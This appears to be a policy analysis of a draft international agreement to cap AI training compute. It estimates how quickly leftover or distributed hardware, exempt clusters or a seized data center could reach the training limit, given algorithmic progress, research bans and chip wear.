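A project with limited computation might not benefit fully from improvements that developers made for giant training runs. The evidence comes mainly from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold.

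Most of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes help more in larger runs. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from developers applying a few ideas at ever larger scales. If so, a cap on the size of training runs would slow progress even without a ban on research.

A run at the training limit of 10^24 FLOP would still benefit from nearly everything the study covers, because it is ten times larger than the scale at which the study puts the gain at 20,000-fold. Runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval under the draft, would benefit much less. The study's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so its result at 10^23 FLOP is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

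Better training data probably explains much of the rest. Developers now filter their text heavily, generate some of it with other models and spend billions of dollars a year on data. According to Epoch AI's review, capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training computation. Better data would explain that more easily than scale would. Data files are easy to copy and would still exist after an agreement took effect.

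### How far a research ban would slow progress

Nobody has estimated how much the draft's restrictions on research, which also cover methods for training across scattered hardware, would slow progress. To show why this matters, the table gives the number of years after each model's release before a run at the training limit could match that model's capability. The last column assumes, for illustration only, that a ban slows progress to a tenth of its previous pace.

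| Level of capability | Original FLOP | At 3-fold a year | At 10-fold a year | At a tenth of the 10-fold pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 1 year | 0.5 years | 5 years |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 years | 0.8 years | 8 years |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 3.8 years | 1.8 years | 18 years |
| Largest models of 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 6.5 years | 3.1 years | 31 years |

At either of the faster rates, the threefold margin that Scher and colleagues left below DeepSeek-V3 is already gone. They expected some of this, since they assumed an agreement would take a year or two to come into force. The more important comparison is with the best open models at the time it does, because a new training run adds little danger unless it produces a better model than people can already download.

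The small number of leading researchers is the best reason to expect a ban to work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The head of one of Amazon's AI laboratories said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Governments could interview many of these researchers and keep track of where they work. Most would probably obey the law, and without journals, conferences and funding the rest would find it harder to build on one another's work. However, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge.

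Chip monitoring would not stop small experiments. Every run in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* was at least 10,000 times smaller than the draft's monitoring threshold, and an exempt cluster could do thousands of such runs. But researchers would have trouble finding out which of their ideas work in large models. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

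Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. A similar discovery during a ban could come with little warning. If authorities noticed it, they could lower the training limit, but the lower limit would only help with hardware they monitor.

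AI models could also do some of the forbidden research themselves. Scher and colleagues thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to make much difference. Models have improved a great deal since then, and their draft agreement would let people keep using the ones that exist when it takes effect. If those models can find better training methods, authorities would have to monitor what people do with them, as well as watching a few thousand researchers. They could not monitor copies running on the remainder.

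## How long training on the remainder would take

If 0.1 percent of the hardware left outside a consolidation agreement joined one training run, it would reach the training limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. A run as large as Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take 17 years. Either time could be about a hundred times longer or shorter, mainly because nobody knows how many owners would take part. Better algorithms would shorten both times far faster than worn-out chips would lengthen them, unless a ban on research slowed progress to about a tenth of its past pace.

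### One exempt cluster

The largest exempt cluster, 16 H100s, is rated at 1.58 × 10^16 16-bit operations per second. The draft assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles that speed, and 50 percent utilization, which halves it again, so the useful speed is the same. Dividing the size of a run by this speed gives the first row of the table.

| Arithmetic and utilization | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
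|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, 50% | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 16-bit, 50% | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years | 2,000 years |
| 16-bit, 40% | 18 days | 183 days | 5 years | 2,500 years |

Switching from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic halves the chips' speed, so it doubles every training time. The format doesn't change how large a run the draft agreement permits. Scher and colleagues count the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts as much toward the training limit as a 16-bit one.

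*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested a theory about how long developers train, using data on 95 training runs. The longest run lasted six months, a quarter of the two years in the first row.

### A million H100-equivalents

This example applies the formula to a remainder of 1 million H100-equivalents. It uses 16-bit arithmetic because many older chips have no 8-bit mode suitable for training.

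1. The rated speed of the hardware is 9.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s.
2. At 40 percent utilization, it does about 4 × 10^20 useful operations per second.
3. In one data center, it would finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 15 days.
4. With the sixfold loss that Epoch AI extrapolates for 10,000 sites, the run would take 88 days.
5. If only 1 percent of the hardware took part, it would take 24 years.

A run at the training limit is 500 times smaller than Grok 4's, so the same 1 percent would finish it in 17 or 18 days. The network would be far too slow to repeat Grok 4's training run, but someone could use it to break the agreement within a month.

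The sixfold loss is too low for the larger network and too high for the smaller one. A million H100-equivalents in exempt clusters of 16 would occupy 62,500 sites, for which Epoch AI's extrapolation gives a loss of between eight- and ninefold. One percent of them would occupy 625 sites, where the loss is about 3.5-fold. With these corrections, the estimate of 88 days rises to about 125, the estimate of 24 years falls to 14, and the run at the training limit takes 10 days. A network that loses participants therefore slows down somewhat less than proportionally, because a smaller network is more efficient.

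### The full range

The table below applies the formula to the whole remainder. The central estimate is 12 million H100-equivalents, made up of 10 million in gaming cards, 1 million in exempt data-center clusters and 1 million that authorities in member states have missed. Adding the low estimates for these three categories gives 5.5 million, and adding the high estimates gives 26 million. The participation rates are the low, middle and high values from the evidence on past networks.

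Utilization is assumed to be 40 percent for all networks. Distributed efficiency is assumed to be 0.5 for the smallest networks, which would have a few to a few dozen sites, and 0.2 for the middle ones, which would have around a thousand. The largest networks would have more than 10,000 sites, so their efficiency is assumed to be 0.1, the bottom of the central range for 10,000 sites.

| Participation | Remainder (millions) | H100-equivalents in the run | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
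|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 5.5 | 55 | 106 days | 2.9 years | 29 years | 1,500 years |
| 0.001% | 12 | 120 | 49 days | 1.3 years | 13 years | 670 years |
| 0.001% | 26 | 260 | 22 days | 225 days | 6.2 years | 310 years |
| 0.1% | 5.5 | 5,500 | 2.7 days | 27 days | 266 days | 36 years |
| 0.1% | 12 | 12,000 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 122 days | 17 years |
| 0.1% | 26 | 26,000 | 13 hours | 5.6 days | 56 days | 7.7 years |
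| 10% | 5.5 | 550,000 | 1.3 hours | 13 hours | 5.3 days | 266 days |
| 10% | 12 | 1.2 million | 35 minutes | 5.8 hours | 2.4 days | 122 days |
| 10% | 26 | 2.6 million | 16 minutes | 2.7 hours | 1.1 days | 56 days |

In practice, nobody could finish a training run over the internet in a few hours. In the internet run that produced Covenant-72B, participants combined their updates about every 21 minutes. At that pace, 5.8 hours would allow only about 17 updates, far too few to train a model. The very short estimates mean that computing power would not be the obstacle.

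Memory also limits the longest runs. Holding one copy of a model that makes good use of 10^27 FLOP would take more than sixty exempt clusters, and nobody has trained a model split across that many sites. The last column is therefore probably too optimistic, even for networks with enough computing power.

The table also treats all hardware alike, although a few data-center chips in one place can matter more than many gaming cards. If authorities missed one data center with 1,000 H100s, it would reach the training limit in 29 days at 40 percent utilization, with no efficiency lost to distributed training. A scattered network with an efficiency of 0.2 would need 5,000 H100-equivalents to match it, or about 125,000 average gaming cards.

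States outside the agreement could do even more with a single site. At the same utilization, a site with 10,000 H100s would need four years for a run the size of Grok 4's, and one with 100,000 would need five months. If a state that stayed out had chips on this scale, its data centers would matter more than all the world's gaming cards.

### Which factor matters most

Participation affects training time more than any other factor. The next table shows how much training time changes as each factor varies across its plausible range while the others stay fixed.

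| Factor | Range | Change in training time |
|---|---|---|
| Participation rate | 0.001% to 10% | 10,000-fold |
| FLOP needed | 10^24 to 10^27 | 1,000-fold |
| Distributed efficiency | 0.03 to 0.5 | 17-fold |
| Size of the remainder | 5.5 million to 26 million | 5-fold |
| Utilization (16-bit) | 20% to 60% | 3-fold |

Efficiency falls as participation rises, because larger networks waste more of their computing power. In the full table, going from the lowest participation rate to the highest therefore shortens the run about 2,000-fold instead of 10,000-fold. That is still a larger effect than that of the FLOP needed, which changes the length of the run 1,000-fold. If the goal were only to improve an existing open model with 10^23 FLOP, the range of FLOP needed would widen to 10,000-fold.

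Better data on gaming cards would therefore not help much, since even a perfect worldwide count would remove only part of a fivefold uncertainty.

If the remainder is 12 million H100-equivalents, a one-year training run would need about 160 of them (0.0013 percent) to reach 10^24 FLOP, about 2,700 (0.02 percent) to reach 10^25 FLOP, and about 400,000 (3.3 percent) to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Folding@home, the volunteer project for medical research, attracted several times the share needed for 10^25 FLOP. Only paid cryptocurrency mining has ever mobilized as much as 3.3 percent of the world's graphics hardware.

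Putting the chips in one building would reduce the last figure to 40,000, because no computing power would be lost to distributed training. A state that requisitioned 75,000 H100-equivalents could repeat Grok 4's run in about 195 days if it could connect gaming cards nearly as well as data-center chips. That assumption is generous because the cards have so little memory.

### What a seized data center could do

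A government that broke the agreement openly would not need the remainder, because it could train at its monitored sites. A monitored site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach the training limit in seven hours at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, or in under three hours on the draft's more optimistic assumptions. Epoch AI dates the first data center of this size to September 2024, and the largest sites are now several times bigger. A site with 700,000 H100-equivalents would take an hour to reach the limit and three weeks to repeat Grok 4's training run.

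A scattered network with an efficiency of 0.1 would need a million H100-equivalents, about 8 percent of the central estimate of the remainder, to match the site with 100,000. Consolidation thus leaves the most computing power at sites that inspectors can watch but a host government can seize.

The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an airport with international flights to any registered cluster within 12 hours. That would be too slow to stop a seized site of this size from passing 10^24 FLOP, unless inspectors were already there or could shut it down remotely. A run the size of Grok 4's would take the same site nearly five months, which leaves much more time for sanctions or force.

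Scher and colleagues acknowledge this objection in discussing breakout, an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it. If governments destroyed the existing chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would instead keep the chips so that people can go on using existing models, and they rely on other states to notice a breakout and disable the site. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a last resort between these two policies. States could power off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states check, but they would lose the models that ran on them.

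### How fast chips wear out

The training times so far are for hardware that exists today. Some of it will fail every year, so a long enough agreement could outlast the problem of the remainder. How long that would take depends on failure rates, and the evidence on those conflicts.

The common claim that AI chips last at most three years rests on weak evidence. Goedecke traces it to an anonymous Google employee, probably speaking in a paid interview for investors (*AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*). Better evidence comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge that ran from 2012 to 2019. In the best-cooled part of its cabinets, more than 95 percent of the graphics chips survived three years. After six years, survival in that part ranged from just over 60 percent in the warmer positions to more than 90 percent in the coolest. This is a loss of between 2 and 8 percent a year.

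AI Impacts took its three-year lifespan from research on the same machine. Cooling may explain part of the disagreement, since Goedecke's figures exclude the hotter upper sections, where chips failed sooner. Other evidence mostly points to long lifespans. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, and Google has reported eight-year-old TPUs still running at full load. But both companies have an interest in making their hardware look durable.

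Newer chips run hotter and may fail more often. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites a Meta study of its Llama model that found an annual failure rate of 9 percent. The article also reports that critics such as the investor Michael Burry expect AI chips to last two or three years, while Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six.

Much of this dispute is about money, because a company may replace a working chip when a newer one does more with the same electricity. Epoch AI found that chips drop out of frontier training after about four years, but they still work at that point. Someone training a forbidden model would have little access to newer chips and would presumably keep using the old ones until they broke.

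A loss of 10 percent a year is therefore a reasonable assumption, though probably a little high for chips that owners use lightly. At that rate, 48 percent of the hardware still works after seven years.

Wear also limits how much a fixed set of chips can ever do. If the number of working chips falls by 10 percent a year, their total lifetime work equals about nine and a half years at their original speed. Any training run that the tables above list as taking longer than this would never finish unless owners replaced the chips that fail. An exempt cluster of 16 H100s could do less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP in its lifetime, under 1 percent of Grok 4's training run. The middle network of 12,000 H100-equivalents would stop a little over halfway through.

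### What new gaming cards add

People will keep buying graphics cards, and authorities may not track them. Recent shipments add about 0.7 million H100-equivalents a quarter, or 2.8 million a year. In a simple model, the remainder each year is last year's stock, minus the share that failed, plus the new cards.

If sales stay constant, the stock of gaming cards approaches yearly sales divided by the fraction of the stock lost each year. At a 10 percent yearly loss, that is 28 million H100-equivalents. The estimate of 10 million for today's cards assumed that desktop cards last about five years, which implies a yearly loss closer to 20 percent and a long-run stock of 14 million. Both long-run figures exceed today's estimate, so the remainder grows if sales continue.

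The table shows its size after seven years, starting from 12 million. The last row assumes that new cards become 1.35 times faster each year for the same money, which is Epoch AI's estimate for AI hardware.

| New gaming cards | 10% yearly loss for all chips | 20% for gaming cards, 10% for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 million | 3 million |
| Same sales as today | 20 million | 14 million |
| Same sales, faster cards every year | 54 million | 44 million |

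So the remainder shrinks only if governments also restrict or track gaming cards. But the largest difference in the table is 18-fold, from 3 million to 54 million, which is much smaller than the effect of participation.

A delay before the agreement starts would add data-center chips too. If sales keep growing at the 2.5-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI found, the world's stock of AI chips will grow from about 40 million H100-equivalents to 100 million in a year. If authorities missed the same share of this larger stock, the missed chips would increase from 1 million to 2.5 million, and with new gaming cards the remainder would be about a fifth larger. This would shorten training much less than a year of algorithmic progress, which at the historical rate would cut the required computation to a third.

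### Better algorithms against worn-out chips

If algorithmic progress cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year, seven years of progress would cut it about 2,000-fold. Losing 10 percent of the cards each year without replacing them would roughly double the training time over the same period. Together, these changes would cut the time needed to reach a given capability to about a thousandth. The middle network could then match the capability of a Grok 4-sized run in six days instead of 17 years.

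Progress of only 11 percent a year is enough to cancel a 10 percent annual loss of chips. If a research ban slowed progress from threefold a year to a tenth of that pace, or 1.12-fold a year, training on the old hardware would take about as long after seven years as on the first day. For the remainder to become less dangerous over time, a ban would have to slow progress even more, and authorities would have to keep new hardware out.

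Scher and colleagues point out that, to maintain the same safety, the cluster size that authorities must monitor would also fall threefold a year. A limit of 16 H100s today would fall to about five after one year, less than two after two years, and 0.2 after four years, the equivalent of a single RTX 5090 gaming card.

Barnett warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. At 40 percent utilization, an RTX 5090 does about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. Training Kimi K2.5 took about 2,200 times as much. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year, a year of training on one card could match Kimi K2.5 about seven years after its release. If it fell 60-fold a year, the highest rate Barnett cites, that could happen two years after release. The card can hold only about 2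 billion parameters during training, so much smaller models would also have to become as capable as Kimi K2.5.

A cap on training could lower these rates even without a research ban, because most of the gains measured in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) grow with the size of the training run. Developing and testing the best improvements also took large amounts of computation, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

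A crude calculation shows how large this slowdown might be. Epoch AI converts the gains reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to a rate of 2.23-fold a year for training at 10^23 FLOP. If algorithmic progress were threefold a year and a cap removed all of those gains, about 1.35-fold a year would remain. A slow case of 1.5-fold a year is therefore plausible even if authorities enforce the research ban badly. Seven years at that rate would cut the computation needed 17-fold, and training would still be eight times faster than at the start after allowing for wear on the chips.

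### The longest run that makes sense

When algorithms improve quickly, starting a very long training run immediately is a mistake, because a later run with better methods can overtake it. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to calculate a limit on how long developers should train. It models a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline and must choose when to start.

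1. Suppose methods improve at a continuous rate *g*, the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement. For threefold a year, *g* is ln 3, or 1.10.
2. The value of each operation depends on the methods available at the start, so it grows in proportion to e^(gs), where *s* is the starting time.
3. If the deadline is *D*, the run lasts D − s years, and its total value is proportional to e^(gs) × (D − s).
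4. Setting the derivative with respect to *s* to zero gives g × (D − s) = 1, so the best length is 1/g.

If several things improve at once, such as algorithms, chips and budgets, their rates add up:

T = 1 / (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + ...)

Here T is the length, in years, of the longest sensible training run. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated it at 3.6 years if only hardware improves, 1.2 years if software improves too, and 6.5 months if budgets also grow. Epoch AI later updated the estimate for hardware and software, using yearly progress of threefold in algorithms and 1.35-fold in hardware. These are continuous rates of 1.10 and 0.30 a year, which sum to 1.40 and give a T of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach this limit around 2027.

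For a fixed set of old chips, only software progress limits how long a run is worth continuing. The longest sensible run is 11 months if software efficiency grows threefold a year, and 2.5 years if it grows 1.5-fold. Growing membership would not change these limits much if new members could join during the run, because the organizers would have no reason to wait for them. Similarly, in the original analysis, budget growth does not affect the limit when a developer can add new chips during the run.

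A network facing one of the long runs in the earlier tables, such as a 17-year run, would finish sooner if it waited until improved methods had shortened the run to the longest sensible length, 1/g years, and then started. If the run would take T₀ years with today's methods, the earliest finish is (1 + ln(g × T₀)) / g years from now. If T₀ is already shorter than 1/g, the network should start at once.

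The next table shows the earliest that training could finish for a model that would take 5 × 10^26 FLOP with the methods available when the agreement begins. It uses the central remainder and assumes that owners replace failed chips. The exempt cluster uses 8-bit arithmetic, as in the draft.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Longest sensible run | One exempt cluster | 0.001% participation | 0.1% participation | 10% participation |
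|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 1,000 years | 670 years | 17 years | 4 months |
| 1.12-fold | 9 years | 52 years | 48 years | 15 years | 4 months |
| 1.5-fold | 2.5 years | 17 years | 16 years | 7 years | 4 months |
| 3-fold | 11 months | 7 years | 7 years | 3.6 years | 4 months |
| 10-fold | 5 months | 4 years | 4 years | 2 years | 4 months |

Over several years, the pace of research can therefore matter more than participation. Without any progress, a hundredfold increase in participation, from 0.001 to 0.1 percent, cuts the time from 670 years to 17. With threefold progress, the same increase cuts it from seven years to just under four. At that pace, even a single legal cluster would catch up within a decade, provided the improved methods also made the model small enough to fit in the cluster's memory.

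The theory behind the limit does not describe developers' behavior very well. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* found that the average run used chips that had come out two and a half years earlier, which makes little sense if developers time their runs to get the best hardware. Researchers at the open-source group EleutherAI said they didn't plan this way, because hardware improves in jumps and new methods are hard to predict. The longest run in the data lasted six months, though, which fits all but the strictest version of the limit. Epoch AI replied that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the disadvantages of a late release, but that it still expected a limit of about a year while progress stayed fast.

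Some of these objections are weaker for a network built from the remainder. It would have no new generation of data-center chips to wait for and no competitors to beat to market. But its organizers would find progress even harder to predict than companies do, because the research they were waiting for would be illegal and mostly secret. They could also adopt some improvements partway through a run, which would make an early start less wasteful than the formula assumes.
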